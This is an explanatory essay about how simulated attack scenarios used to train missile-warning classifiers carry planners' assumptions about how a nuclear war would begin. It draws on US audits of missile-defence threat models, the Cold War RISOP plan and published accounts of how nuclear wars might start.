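# How synthetic attack scenarios carry planners' assumptions about how a nuclear war would begin

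## Missile warning and the absence of real attacks to learn from

Missile warning is the detection and reporting of missile launches by satellites and radars. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first large warning networks during the Cold War, so that their leaders would learn of a nuclear attack while the missiles were still in the air. Attack characterisation is the judgement, made after a warning, of what kind of attack the launches represent, including its size, origin, targets and likely purpose. Software has long helped with this work, and militaries are now exploring machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

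No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so no sensor has recorded such an attack. The only two nuclear weapons used in war were dropped from bombers, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Anyone who wants to train a model to recognise a nuclear missile attack must therefore invent examples, deciding who fires, what they fire, from where, at which targets and in what political situation. Those choices depend on beliefs about how a nuclear war would begin, and training can build those beliefs into the model.

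### How sensors build up a warning

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. While the engines burn, their exhaust gives off intense infrared radiation that satellites can detect against the cooler Earth. The United States launched the first satellites of its Defense Support Program in the early 1970s to detect this radiation. They orbit about 22,000 miles up, each staying above the same part of the globe. According to *Missile Warning*, an overview from 2003, they are normally the first system to detect a launch, and in the 1991 Gulf War they detected Iraqi Scud missiles in time to warn people in Israel and Saudi Arabia. The newer satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) do the same job with more sensitive instruments.

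Warning officers learn from the exhaust where the missile was launched and, once the engines stop, roughly where it is heading. Radars on the ground then take over. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile until it has climbed high enough. The radar report therefore usually comes minutes after the satellite report, but a radar measures position and speed far more precisely and can count separate objects. The American radars vary in age. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* dates the PAVE PAWS network to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when its purpose was early detection of a Soviet nuclear attack. The US Space Force's Combat Forces Command accepted a new long-range radar at Clear, Alaska, in December 2025.

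The American system relies on both infrared satellites and radar because they measure different things. Sunlight on high cloud can resemble a missile's exhaust to an infrared satellite, as it did in the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, but it returns no radar echo. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, a rule officers call dual phenomenology. According to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, an analysis of an instruction from the command that runs US nuclear forces, the command also uses dual phenomenology to set the threat level of a possible missile event.

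New weapons make this check less reliable. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an aerospace think tank, warned that China and Russia were fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground radars cannot track in time to give warning. Radar confirmation of such a missile might come late or never, and officers would then have to judge a satellite report with little or no other evidence.

### Launch detectors and attack classifiers

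Warning officers must decide whether a heat source is a missile, where it is going, how many others are in the air, and what kind of attack, if any, the launches add up to. Each answer depends on the one before. Officers can use physics to answer most of the early questions, because a rocket engine has a characteristic brightness and burn time, and a missile in free flight follows a path that can be calculated. The last question, however, concerns what the people who launched the missiles are trying to do.

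At the start of the warning process, a launch detector classifies a sensor signal as a missile launch or not. It works on one track at a time, where a track is a series of measurements that software has joined into a single path. At the end of the process, an attack classifier sorts a group of detected launches into a kind of attack, or into "no attack".

Suppose satellites and radars both detect a single missile rising from the northern Pacific and heading for the western United States. A launch detector has done its job once it reports the launch. But the missile could be a test that went off course, an unauthorised firing, the first of several hundred, or a demonstration shot (the use of one or a few nuclear weapons to signal resolve rather than to destroy forces). All of these would produce the same track for the first few minutes, so an attack classifier that rates one as more likely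 must be using something other than the track.

Agahi (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. She argues that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of the political and military context, which AI systems may lack. Her argument can be taken further, because satellite and radar data do not contain that context. A classifier has it only if somebody supplies it, either as live intelligence or through training examples.

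Attack characterisation is already a recognised function of the American system. Saltini and colleagues describe an automated system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, that combines raw sensor feeds and characterises potential threats. They also describe decision-support software that calculates each missile's path, impact point and time to target, then compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alert is genuine. Human analysts check the results. The blog New Space Economy, relaying Space Force fact sheets, reports that the coastal warning radars send "attack characterization data" to national command centres. These sources don't explain how the software characterises an attack, or whether any part of the process uses machine learning.

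### How little time leaders have

The warning sensors are part of a much larger network for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cites an estimate that the network includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to the primer, if the network identified an attack or an anomalous event, the President would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and military advisers.

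That conference would be short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on the command of nuclear forces, missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. If the President wanted to act before the first warheads landed, detection, assessment, the decision and the launch of any reply would all have to fit inside that time. Analysts estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes of it.

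Launch under attack means firing in retaliation after sensors have reported incoming missiles but before those missiles arrive. The option is appealing because land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations and could be destroyed there if they were not launched in time. But Presidents have never been obliged to use it. The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that a President could wait, because bombers could take off early in a crisis and missiles on submarines might survive an attack. It adds that a war growing out of a conflict in Europe, or a more limited Soviet attack, might have left more time to decide, although some analysts believed that launch under attack was the dominant option in the Cold War.

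The option to launch on warning is still disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that some experts think miscalculation is more likely when one person has only minutes to decide. Defenders of the present arrangement answer that a President does not have to launch on warning and that American forces can survive a first strike, a position the Biden administration confirmed in 2022.

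The pressure to respond quickly depends on the kind of attack. The case for a prompt reply is strongest against a disarming first strike, a large attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. It is weak against one missile, or a few aimed at a distant base. When a person or a program labels a group of launches a "disarming first strike", the label also suggests that waiting is dangerous.

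### Learning from examples

Hand-written rules are one way to automate a judgement. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describe rules-based AI as "if-then" reasoning that people craft in advance, giving aircraft autopilots as an example. They also report that Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green think AI in nuclear systems will probably be rules-based because the consequences of failure are so severe.

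Machine learning replaces the written rule with a pattern that a program extracts from data. In its most common form, supervised learning, engineers collect many examples and attach the correct answer, the label, to each: this track was a missile, that one was a gas flare. The model produces its own answer for each example, and a training procedure compares the answer with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. It repeats this many times over. If there are N examples, with inputs x₁ to x_N and labels y₁ to y_N, the procedure looks for the model f that makes

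(1/N) × [ error(f(x₁), y₁) + … + error(f(x_N), y_N) ]

as small as possible. Everything the model picks up enters through that sum. An event unlike any of the N examples contributes nothing to it, and the model's answer to such an event is an extrapolation that nobody has checked.

Hruby and Miller call the resulting weakness brittle failure, and they find it in both approaches. A rules-based system fails when it meets a condition that nobody wrote a rule for, and a learned system fails when it meets a situation outside its training. The absence of real attacks is therefore a problem for rule-writers too, because they must choose thresholds for an event they have never observed. An engineer can read a written threshold and argue with it. With machine learning, the assumption is still there, but it is spread over thousands of training examples and then over the model's internal numbers.

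Launch detectors have plenty of real data to learn from because states test missiles, launch space rockets and fire conventional missiles in war. Military archives hold recordings of these launches and of harmless events that looked like launches. Attack classifiers have no real examples of a nuclear missile attack. Conventional missile salvos help a little, since they show what many simultaneous tracks look like to a sensor, but a conventional salvo against an air base is weak evidence of how a nuclear state would begin a nuclear war.

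When a class has no real examples, engineers fill it with synthetic training data, which are simulated sensor records. They start from a threat model, a technical description of how one type of missile flies and how sensors would detect it. One program uses the threat model to calculate the flight path and the brightness of the exhaust at each moment. A second program works out what a given satellite or radar would register, taking into account cloud, viewing angle and electronic noise. The records don't need to be labeled afterward, because whoever wrote the simulation knows what it represents. Tools for the sensor step are on the market. BAE Systems' *Missile Warning & Missile Tracking* lists simulators that create radiance images, pictures of the infrared light reaching a sensor, with objects embedded in them, although the company presents these as aids to satellite design, not as a source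 of training data.

To simulate an attack rather than a launch, someone must also specify how many missiles are fired, from where, at which targets and in what circumstances. This specification is called an attack scenario, and a threat library is a collection of scenarios and threat models. Hruby and Miller note that signatures of ballistic missile launches exist, but that physical modelling of rocket combustion may have to supplement them for newer or less tested missiles. A test flight can expose errors in the exhaust model, but not in the attack scenario.

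### Machine learning in missile warning so far

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) gives the most direct public account of the American position. It summarizes an unclassified workshop with 30 participants from government, research institutes and universities. According to the report, the United States uses "classic", rules-based AI to fuse data for early warning and is "likely exploring" machine learning.

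One launch-detection project is documented in some detail. In 2022 a team at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, won an internal competition with a proposal to use machine learning to weed out false missile tracks. Sodders (2023) explains in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that the software is needed because personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures describe the same stream of data, only about five events a month are real. The software weighs dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, gives a figure of 70% on its undated *Ground Systems* page,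 which also identifies the data as archived real and false SBIRS tracks.

The record of no lost events may rest on few real launches. At the operational ratio of 1,200 to one, 100,000 tracks would include only about 80 real launches, and losing none of 80 is still compatible with a true loss rate of 3 or 4%. The engineers may well have used a higher share of real launches, but the Space Force did not publish the mix. Public descriptions also differ on what happens to a rejected track. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators are shown, while John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would still present a doubtful object to a human operator, who would decide. Operators would see a wrongly rejected launch under Stengel's description but not under Sodders's.

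The software was trained on real-world data, but Stengel said that when a country modifies a weapon or brings out a new one, the company has to "add them to the training scenarios". He did not explain where the examples for a new weapon come from. If a missile has rarely or never flown, they probably come from intelligence estimates and simulation, so even a launch detector with a good archive of real data may depend partly on someone's description of the threat.

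Space Systems Command expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that it would enter use that year. No public announcement that it did so has been found. On 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command, a Space Force warning squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery of FORGE, a broader replacement for the ground software that processes satellite warning data. In its announcement, Space Systems Command credited another company, SciTec, with the processing software and did not mention machine learning. The false-track tool may be running inside the older system, may have been absorbed into the new one or may have been dropped.

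A more recent project comes closer to attack characterisation. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use, invited companies to propose AI tools that would merge satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a current picture of space and missile threats. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, says that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current". DIU wants software that continuously updates models of weapons' performance and assigns events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns". It should deliver results within five seconds, ideally two, and be able to supply automated workflows as well as human analysts. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the call alongside other efforts to bring AI into missile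 defence, including partnerships between Northrop Grumman and Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI.

DIU's call favours bidders who can generate or use synthetic data and simulation "to evaluate current and future threat scenarios". Future scenarios have to be imagined. The call also requires documentation of the training data and how it was generated so that the government can evaluate them, which suggests that officials know the data deserves inspection. The documentation would not go to the public. Agahi discusses the call as part of the modernisation of nuclear command systems, though the call does not mention nuclear warning. DIU has not publicly announced an award.

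Little public information exists beyond these projects. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of the American system is classified and that they inferred parts of their account from open literature. No known public source describes the training data of a deployed nuclear warning model in any country or shows that a learned attack classifier is in service.

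## What a threat library and an attack scenario contain

The United States has published little about the data behind its warning software, but it has published a good deal about the simulated enemy missiles used in missile defence. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) develops weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, and its system uses some of the same sensors that provide nuclear warning, including the SBIRS satellites and the upgraded early warning radars. Government auditors have examined its simulations several times. The people who run warning software may build their simulations differently, but the missile defence record is still the best public guide because the intelligence centres that describe foreign missiles to MDA also serve the rest of the Defense Department.

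### Four terms

A threat model describes one type of missile. It combines a trajectory model, which gives the missile's position and speed at each moment, with a signature model, which gives what a sensor would register, such as the infrared brightness of the exhaust or the strength of the radar echo. It contains nothing about why anyone would fire the missile. *Missile Defense* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, uses the term more broadly to include scenario data. The narrower meaning is more useful for tracing assumptions because it separates facts about the missile from beliefs about its owners.

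An attack scenario specifies seven things: who fires, which weapons, from which places, how many, with what timing, at which targets and in what political situation. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) defines a scenario more loosely, as a combination of events and conditions that describes a situation and the ways it could develop. A training scenario has to be more definite because a simulation requires exact inputs, such as twelve launches, each at a stated second from a stated place, rather than "several missiles."

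A threat library holds models and scenarios together. The American intelligence agencies keep a similarly named library of different material. GAO described it as a digital library of some 300 "threat modules" on topics such as electronic warfare, air-to-air missiles and adversary tactics, each with projections 20 years ahead. Analysts assemble modules into a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report for each major weapons programme, covering an adversary's strategy, tactics, forces and technology. Someone still has to choose numbers before a VOLT report can be used to simulate an attack.

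Scenario weights are the shares of the training data that come from each scenario. If a library has K scenarios, and engineers generate n₁ records from the first, n₂ from the second and so on, up to a total of N, then the weight of scenario k is

w_k = n_k / N

and all the weights add up to 1. The weight of a whole kind of attack is the sum of the weights of its scenarios. Take a made-up library of 200 scenarios with 500 records each. If 150 of the scenarios are disarming first strikes and four are demonstration shots, the disarming strikes have a combined weight of 75% and the demonstration shots 2%. Nobody has to believe that three in four nuclear wars would begin with a disarming strike for that figure to arise. It follows from how many scenarios of each kind people happened to write, and a model trained on the records will treat it as a fact about how common each attack is.

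### From a test flight to a training record

Suppose a fictional country has flown a new truck-launched intercontinental missile six times, and an engineer wants to add an attack with this missile to a training set. Each missile took off from the same test range, climbed steeply, and dropped one dummy warhead into the sea.

The work begins with intelligence analysts. According to GAO, the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center assesses long-range missiles, the Office of Naval Intelligence covers those on submarines and ships, and a centre within the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) handles shorter-range ones. In an unclassified briefing, DIA (2025) showed that the last centre's technical analysis and simulation draw on human sources, intercepted communications, open publications, imagery, electronic emissions and measured signatures. For the fictional missile, satellites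 have recorded how brightly and how long each engine burned, and radars have followed the flight. These measurements come from a small sample of six launches, all from one place.

The analysts then estimate what nobody has observed. The test flights were steep, so they don't show the path the missile would take in war. The missile may be able to carry three warheads, or decoys, but the tests showed neither. The engines can lift only so much, and the analysts must judge whether the country's engineers have made warheads light enough for three to fit. Leaving decoys out would also be a judgement, and GAO cites a public intelligence assessment that nearly all adversaries with ballistic missiles have devised ways to confuse missile defences. The analysts put their conclusions in a reference document that gives the missile's size, performance and signature. Intelligence officials told GAO that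 such documents take months to prepare, and sometimes a year or longer.

Modellers, who in missile defence are MDA's own staff and contractors, turn the reference document into a working threat model. Their simulations need more detail than intelligence analysts usually produce, so they fill the gaps with engineering judgement. Intelligence officials urged MDA to carry their caveats along with the data. An analyst may write that the missile "could carry up to three warheads", but the program needs a number. When a modeller enters 3, the "could" and the "up to" are lost unless someone records them elsewhere.

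The simulated flight needs almost no opinion. At each instant the program adds up the forces on the missile:

mass × acceleration = thrust + air resistance + weight

where each force has a direction as well as a size. It moves the missile forward a fraction of a second, reduces the mass by the fuel burned, and repeats. After the engines stop and the missile leaves the atmosphere, only gravity matters. Two competent engineers who start with the same threat model will get very nearly the same path, and a seventh test flight could show both of them to be wrong.

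Then the scenario writer chooses the attack. In this example, the country fires 40 missiles within three minutes, from four regions, at American missile silos and two bomber bases, on the ninth day of a conventional war. Physical limits still apply, since a country can't fire more missiles than it has or reach targets beyond their range. Analysts can count launchers, but satellite measurements don't explain why the country fires 40 missiles and not four, why it targets silos, or why it attacks on the ninth day. The evidence for those choices comes from military writings, exercises, intercepted conversations and former officers' recollections. GAO lists DIA's regional centres as the analysts of foreign strategy and doctrine, while another DIA office projects countries' future forces. Their work can show what a general staff has prepared for, but nobody, including the enemy, can test what a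 frightened leader would order.

In missile defence, MDA picks the threat models for a test together with military users and the testing offices. But no public source names the people who write, or would write, attack scenarios for nuclear warning software.

Finally, a program renders the attack as sensor data. For an infrared satellite, the strength of the signal from one missile is roughly

signal = (brightness of exhaust × share of light that gets through the air) / distance²

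The program works this out for each of the 40 missiles at each moment, places the results on the satellite's grid of detectors, and adds cloud, glare and electronic noise. The engineer may then vary the weather, the season and the exact launch times to make 500 records from the one scenario. Every record gets the label the scenario writer chose, "disarming first strike", so all 500 share that writer's assumption about the enemy. Another writer could have labeled the same 40 tracks a limited strike on nuclear forces.

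Opinion therefore enters this chain in two places. The threat library contains opinions about capabilities, such as warheads and decoys, which later flights or captured hardware can correct. The scenario writer adds opinions about intentions, and without a war there may never be evidence to correct them.

Threat models already affect what deployed equipment does. GAO reported that MDA uses its threat models as the foundation for the algorithms its sensors and interceptors use to pick out the lethal object among debris and decoys. GAO didn't say whether any of these algorithms use machine learning, and identifying a warhead is a narrower problem than judging what kind of war has begun.

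### Who checks the models

Defense Department policy requires the director of DIA to validate threat models, which means judging how accurately each one represents the real weapon for the model's intended use. GAO found in December 2019 that MDA had not obtained this validation for any of the many threat models it had built since 2004. MDA built its own models because the intelligence agencies' models generally would not run in its simulations, and because the committee that coordinates ballistic missile intelligence had told MDA that it lacked the staff to produce as many detailed models as MDA wanted.

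Officials disagreed about how well MDA's models matched the intelligence. In August 2018 the Army told MDA in a memorandum that independent testers could certify only some of the threat models in a recent ground test, although they had traced the models in other tests. The next month, MDA told intelligence officials that it could trace every target, model and test back to their data. Intelligence officials worried most about the engineering judgements, which they thought could make the defence perform well or badly in simulation "for reasons not based on the actual threat".

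The auditors also cited a 2008 article from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that had worked on MDA's threat models. The article described pressure on modellers to tailor simulated enemy missiles to the defence that engineers could currently build. Someone building a warning classifier could face a similar temptation, since attacks that show up clearly on the sensors would produce better test scores.

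MDA's argument has some merit. A developer has to consider missiles that nobody has seen yet, and intelligence officials accepted this. MDA also said that the intelligence agencies couldn't build models as quickly as it needed them. The Defense Department objected that readers of the audit might think MDA did no validation, and GAO replied that MDA's internal checks were not a comparable substitute for DIA's. MDA's own director also seems to have been uneasy. In April 2018 he wrote to staff that the agency's culture tolerated insufficiently vetted models.

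DIA's approval would be worth less for attack scenarios than for missiles. The closest thing to a scenario that DIA validates is the VOLT report, which covers an adversary's strategy and tactics. GAO lists consistency with existing intelligence positions as one of the criteria for validating the report. That is a sensible test for a missile's burn time, because the existing position probably rests on measurements. For an enemy's intentions, it checks whether the writer agrees with the prevailing view, so a reviewer could catch an eccentric assumption and still approve one that everybody shares.

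The formal arrangements have improved since 2019. GAO has closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. In May 2022 MDA and the intelligence agencies signed a memorandum making their working group permanent as the Joint Threat Modeling Program, which is meant to produce models that the intelligence agencies can validate. MDA also worked with these agencies on the range of threats for its next homeland defence interceptor.

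Another audit of that interceptor, GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024), found that MDA planned to make key decisions using simulations that did not fully represent how the military intends to use the weapon. According to Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024), officials from the Pentagon's cost assessment office were also concerned that MDA would verify the design with the same models instead of more extensive flight tests, leaving fewer chances to discover an error. The Defense Department rejected four of GAO's five recommendations, arguing that its threat requirements already covered the anticipated threat. GAO later closed all five after senior officials directed MDA to address the risks and MDA roughly tripled its five-year funding request for modelling and simulation.

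The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is less satisfied. The missile defence chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, repeats a warning the office has given since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than MDA develops test targets and threat models. Independent testers now accredit MDA's models at a higher rate, but significant gaps remain. MDA also stopped funding a project to simulate the whole defence system from end to end, as *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reported at the time. DOT&E said that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. MDA restored no money for it in fiscal 2025. Its 2027 budget request includes a new cloud-based simulation for the interceptor, though that may not do the same job.

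DOT&E runs a joint office with DIA to supply and check threat models across the armed forces. The office's database covers more than 2,000 threat representations, models and pieces of foreign equipment, and about 3,380 threats, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*. In fiscal 2025 the office also reviewed the missile defence VOLT report and identified emerging threats for it.

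Nearly all of this scrutiny concerns the missiles themselves. The auditors come closest to attack scenarios when they discuss raid size, the number of missiles arriving together. DOT&E wrote that tests and simulations have covered too little variety in raid sizes, countermeasures and engagements involving several defensive systems. Unlike nuclear warning, missile defence can compare some of its scenarios with real attacks. MDA analysed how its systems performed in real events, and DOT&E called that analysis "highly valuable" for improving software and deciding what to add to future tests. In the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, which gave testers a real raid to compare with their simulated ones.

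### The attack American planners wrote for Moscow

American officers were writing scenarios of nuclear attacks on their own country long before anyone considered using machine learning to do it. The best-known example is the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan (RISOP), a hypothetical Soviet war plan used to test the real American one, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP).

American planning, including the SIOP, drew on Cold War assumptions about a Soviet surprise attack (National Security Archive, 2018). The guidance that the Joint Staff reviewed in 1964 required 95% damage to the highest-priority targets. To find out whether the plan would work after a Soviet strike, planners had to model one.

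In *The RISOP is Dead*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen reconstructed the RISOP's history from declassified and heavily redacted briefings. Shortly after the first SIOP, in the 1960s, officers on the Joint Staff and at Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and land-based missiles, wrote a hypothetical Soviet attack plan based on the latest intelligence about Soviet doctrine and weapons. A Red Planning Board, with members from every service and a chairman from the Joint Staff, coordinated the work. Planners updated the RISOP whenever they updated the SIOP, and ran the two against each other in computer simulations.

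In briefings, officers described the RISOP as one of many plausible courses of action, built on DIA estimates of how Russian forces would operate under their own doctrine. They did not regard it as an intelligence appraisal of Soviet or Russian capabilities, or as a judgement on what Moscow was most likely to do. Kristensen suspects that the RISOP was most likely the planners' best estimate, because they would not have wanted to test the SIOP against anything but the "real" threat. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the plan might have been an excellent guess at how Russian officers would carry out a massive attack without indicating whether Russian leaders would choose one.

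People used the RISOP to test the SIOP, but also to study force structure, arms control, communications, the continuity of government and how many American weapons would survive on the ground. An analyst in any of these fields could have used the plan without its caveat, much as a modeller can with a reference document. A study of survival also needs an attack big enough to threaten survival, so a planner working on that question would have had little use for a single-warhead scenario.

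The Joint Staff seems to have recognised the danger of letting one office write both sides' plans. In late 1996 it gave the job of producing the RISOP to Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command. The Joint Staff kept the Red Planning Board, partly to make sure that the command didn't "cook the books", in the words of one briefing.

The RISOP changed more slowly than the politics around it. The late-1990s versions had Russia attacking the United States, its allies and China, and the board made no changes after 1998. In December 2001 the Bush administration concluded in its Nuclear Posture Review that a nuclear contingency with Russia was plausible but "not expected". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cancelled the RISOP in February 2005. Strategic Command had said in 2004 that it would "continue to produce RISOP-like analysis", under guidance that called for a wider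 range of scenarios than the old plan.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a contractor's 1995 study, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, which found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. At a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leadership heard that a hypothetical American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity. The 1995 study reviewed strategic intelligence in general, so it doesn't prove that the RISOP was wrong. But the planners who wrote the RISOP worked from American intelligence of the same period, and they would have had trouble writing a frightened Soviet Union into the plan if their sources described an aggressive one.

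The RISOP matters here because it was a real attack scenario, maintained for some four decades, with known authors and a known purpose. As far as public records show, nobody trained a model on it. But a team that needed nuclear attack scenarios for a classifier today would probably begin with whatever its planners already had, and those scenarios would still reflect the purposes they were written for.

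### Counting the possible attacks

A rough count gives an idea of how selective any library must be. Suppose the scenario writer chooses among 5 actors, 6 weapon classes, 4 launch regions, 6 attack sizes, 5 timings, 5 target sets and 4 political situations. These numbers are invented, and quite coarse. The number of combinations is

5 × 6 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 72,000

A library of 200 scenarios, all different, would cover 200 / 72,000, or less than 0.3% of them.

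The count depends on how finely the writer divides the world. The National Academies committee describes this as a balancing act, because each extra detail makes a scenario less likely, but a scenario with too few details leaves out what matters. Without the four political situations, only 18,000 combinations remain, and the same 200 scenarios cover 1.1% of them, although the library contains no more information than before. The count can also be too low, because it allows only one weapon class per attack. If an attack could use either one class or two together, there would be 21 options instead of six, and 252,000 combinations.

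Most of the 72,000 are implausible, and a good analyst would throw them out. Some can be rejected on the facts, since a country without missile submarines can't launch from one. Rejecting others depends on a judgment about the enemy, such as that no leader would fire three missiles at a field of hundreds of silos, or that nobody would start a nuclear war in a month of calm. If the analyst rejects 90% of the combinations, the 200 scenarios cover 2.8% of what is left, and if the analyst rejects 99%, they cover 28%. The second figure is ten times higher only because the analyst was more confident about what the enemy would never do.

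A library may not need every combination, because a model may cope with values that fall between its examples. Forty missiles look much like 45 to a satellite. MDA uses this idea when it merges the capabilities of selected threat models into ranges of values, which it calls a parametric threat space. DOT&E has encouraged it to go further and use test threats whose properties engineers can vary methodically. This works for speeds and burn times, where a value halfway between two known missiles describes a missile that somebody could build. But a demonstration shot and a disarming first strike differ in purpose as well as size, so it is hard to say what would lie halfway between them. An attack of medium size could be a failed disarming strike, a large warning or a reply to something the other side had done.

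The range also influences which surprises reach senior officials. When GAO urged MDA to report changes in the threat promptly, the Defense Department answered that its leaders are already told of a relevant change if it exceeds the current threat space. That rule can work for a missile that flies faster than the assumed maximum, because radar can measure its speed. But if planners had rejected an attack plan as implausible, there would be nothing to measure until somebody carried it out.

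## The opening attacks planners have written down, and why they chose those

About eight kinds of opening attack recur in public writing about how a nuclear war might begin. A team filling a threat library today would probably start with those rather than work through tens of thousands of combinations. Several of the eight have very different aims but would produce nearly the same satellite data.

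The National Academies committee sorted the ways a nuclear war could begin into seven classes. In a preventive war, a state attacks a country that has no nuclear weapons, or has only begun to acquire them, to stop it becoming a threat. In a preemptive war, a state strikes because it fears the other side is about to, or because it expects a significant advantage from going first. An escalatory war begins when one side in a conventional war turns to nuclear weapons. In a catalytic war, a state uses nuclear weapons because non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence, or that of an ally it has firmly promised to defend. The committee also listed accidental war, which follows from a mishap; unauthorised war, which a subordinate starts without orders; and misinformed war, in which leaders act on bad information such as a false warning.

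These classes describe why a war starts, but a warning system records launches, and the same launches can fit several classes. The committee warned that its list was not exhaustive, that one scenario could belong to more than one class, and that several scenarios could happen at once. It added that analysts who want to estimate the overall risk must also ask whether the list of scenarios within each class is complete.

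The committee's seven classes have no obvious place for a war that a third country deliberately provokes between two others, perhaps by firing a missile that the victim blames on its main rival. Cold War strategists often called such a war "catalytic", but the committee defined the word differently.

### Eight opening attacks

A disarming first strike in peacetime, which strategists call a bolt out of the blue, shaped much of American planning in the Cold War. The attacker would hope to use surprise to destroy silos, command centres and bombers still on the ground in one blow. A warning system would detect very many launches within a short time, from several regions, with most tracks leading towards nuclear forces. Nothing in the recent news would explain them. Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on detecting nuclear explosions, argued in War on the Rocks'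 *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018) that the United States prepares too little for this attack. They did not claim that it was the most likely way for a war to begin.

The same strike could come during a crisis, when the attacker's main motive would be fear. A leader who believes war is coming anyway may expect to lose any missiles left in their silos. The tracks would look much the same but would appear after days of alerts, and the country under attack would probably have dispersed its bombers and sent more submarines to sea. According to the National Academies, studies of nuclear stability focused on this danger for much of the Cold War.

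*Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for smaller arsenals, attributes part of the danger to American plans. Under a long-standing requirement called damage limitation, the United States must have enough weapons to destroy most of an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary can launch them. The association argues that Russian or Chinese leaders who believed such an attack had begun would have a reason to fire at once.

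An attacker could also try to prevent retaliation by killing the people who would order it. This needs far fewer weapons than destroying hundreds of silos, but they have to arrive quickly, so they would probably come from submarines near the coast or bases close to the border. A warning system would detect a few nearby launches heading for a capital and military headquarters. Soviet leaders feared this attack in the early 1980s. The United States hedges against it with mobile command centres and aircraft that can relay orders if command centres on the ground are destroyed. The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute wrote, in the foreword to a monograph on strategic surprise, that technology seemed to have made short-warning attacks much more likely to be decisive. That judgement was about surprise attack in general and doesn't show that any state plans to open a nuclear war this way.

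A country might open a nuclear war by exploding a weapon high above the atmosphere, which would kill few people directly, to disable the other side's satellites and communications. X-rays from the explosion could damage satellites, and its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy, could damage electronics over a wide area below. A warning system might detect one missile, or a few, whose tracks never come down on a target. If the country had already put the weapon in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, the only launch would have taken place earlier and looked like an ordinary satellite launch. American GPS satellites carry separate sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and Nuño and Standley consider these sensors especially useful for recognising a first strike in space. Their War on the Rocks article also describes how an adversary might persuade American operators that the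 flash was a meteorite.

A state could explode a nuclear weapon over the sea or empty land as a demonstration, hoping to frighten its opponent into backing down. A warning system would detect a single launch, possibly towards nothing of value, or no launch if an aircraft dropped the bomb. In November 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told a Senate committee that NATO had contingency plans for such a demonstration. The Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contradicted him the next day.

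In 2026 American officials talk most about regional nuclear use that grows out of a conventional war. A losing state might use a few weapons to halt an advance, or a winning state might threaten to use them so that its opponent would accept what it had seized. An American policy statement reprinted in *Documentation* (2026) attributes the second possibility to China. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) quotes the Strategic Posture Commission, a panel appointed by Congress, which concluded that Russia relies on its long-range forces to deter a large American reply while it "can escalate to limited nuclear war in theater if it chooses".

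Regional nuclear use would be hard to recognise. Both sides would already be firing conventional missiles, some from launchers that can carry either kind of warhead, and a nuclear weapon would be one missile track among many. Nuño and Standley point out that a missile strike is unmistakably nuclear only when the warhead explodes.

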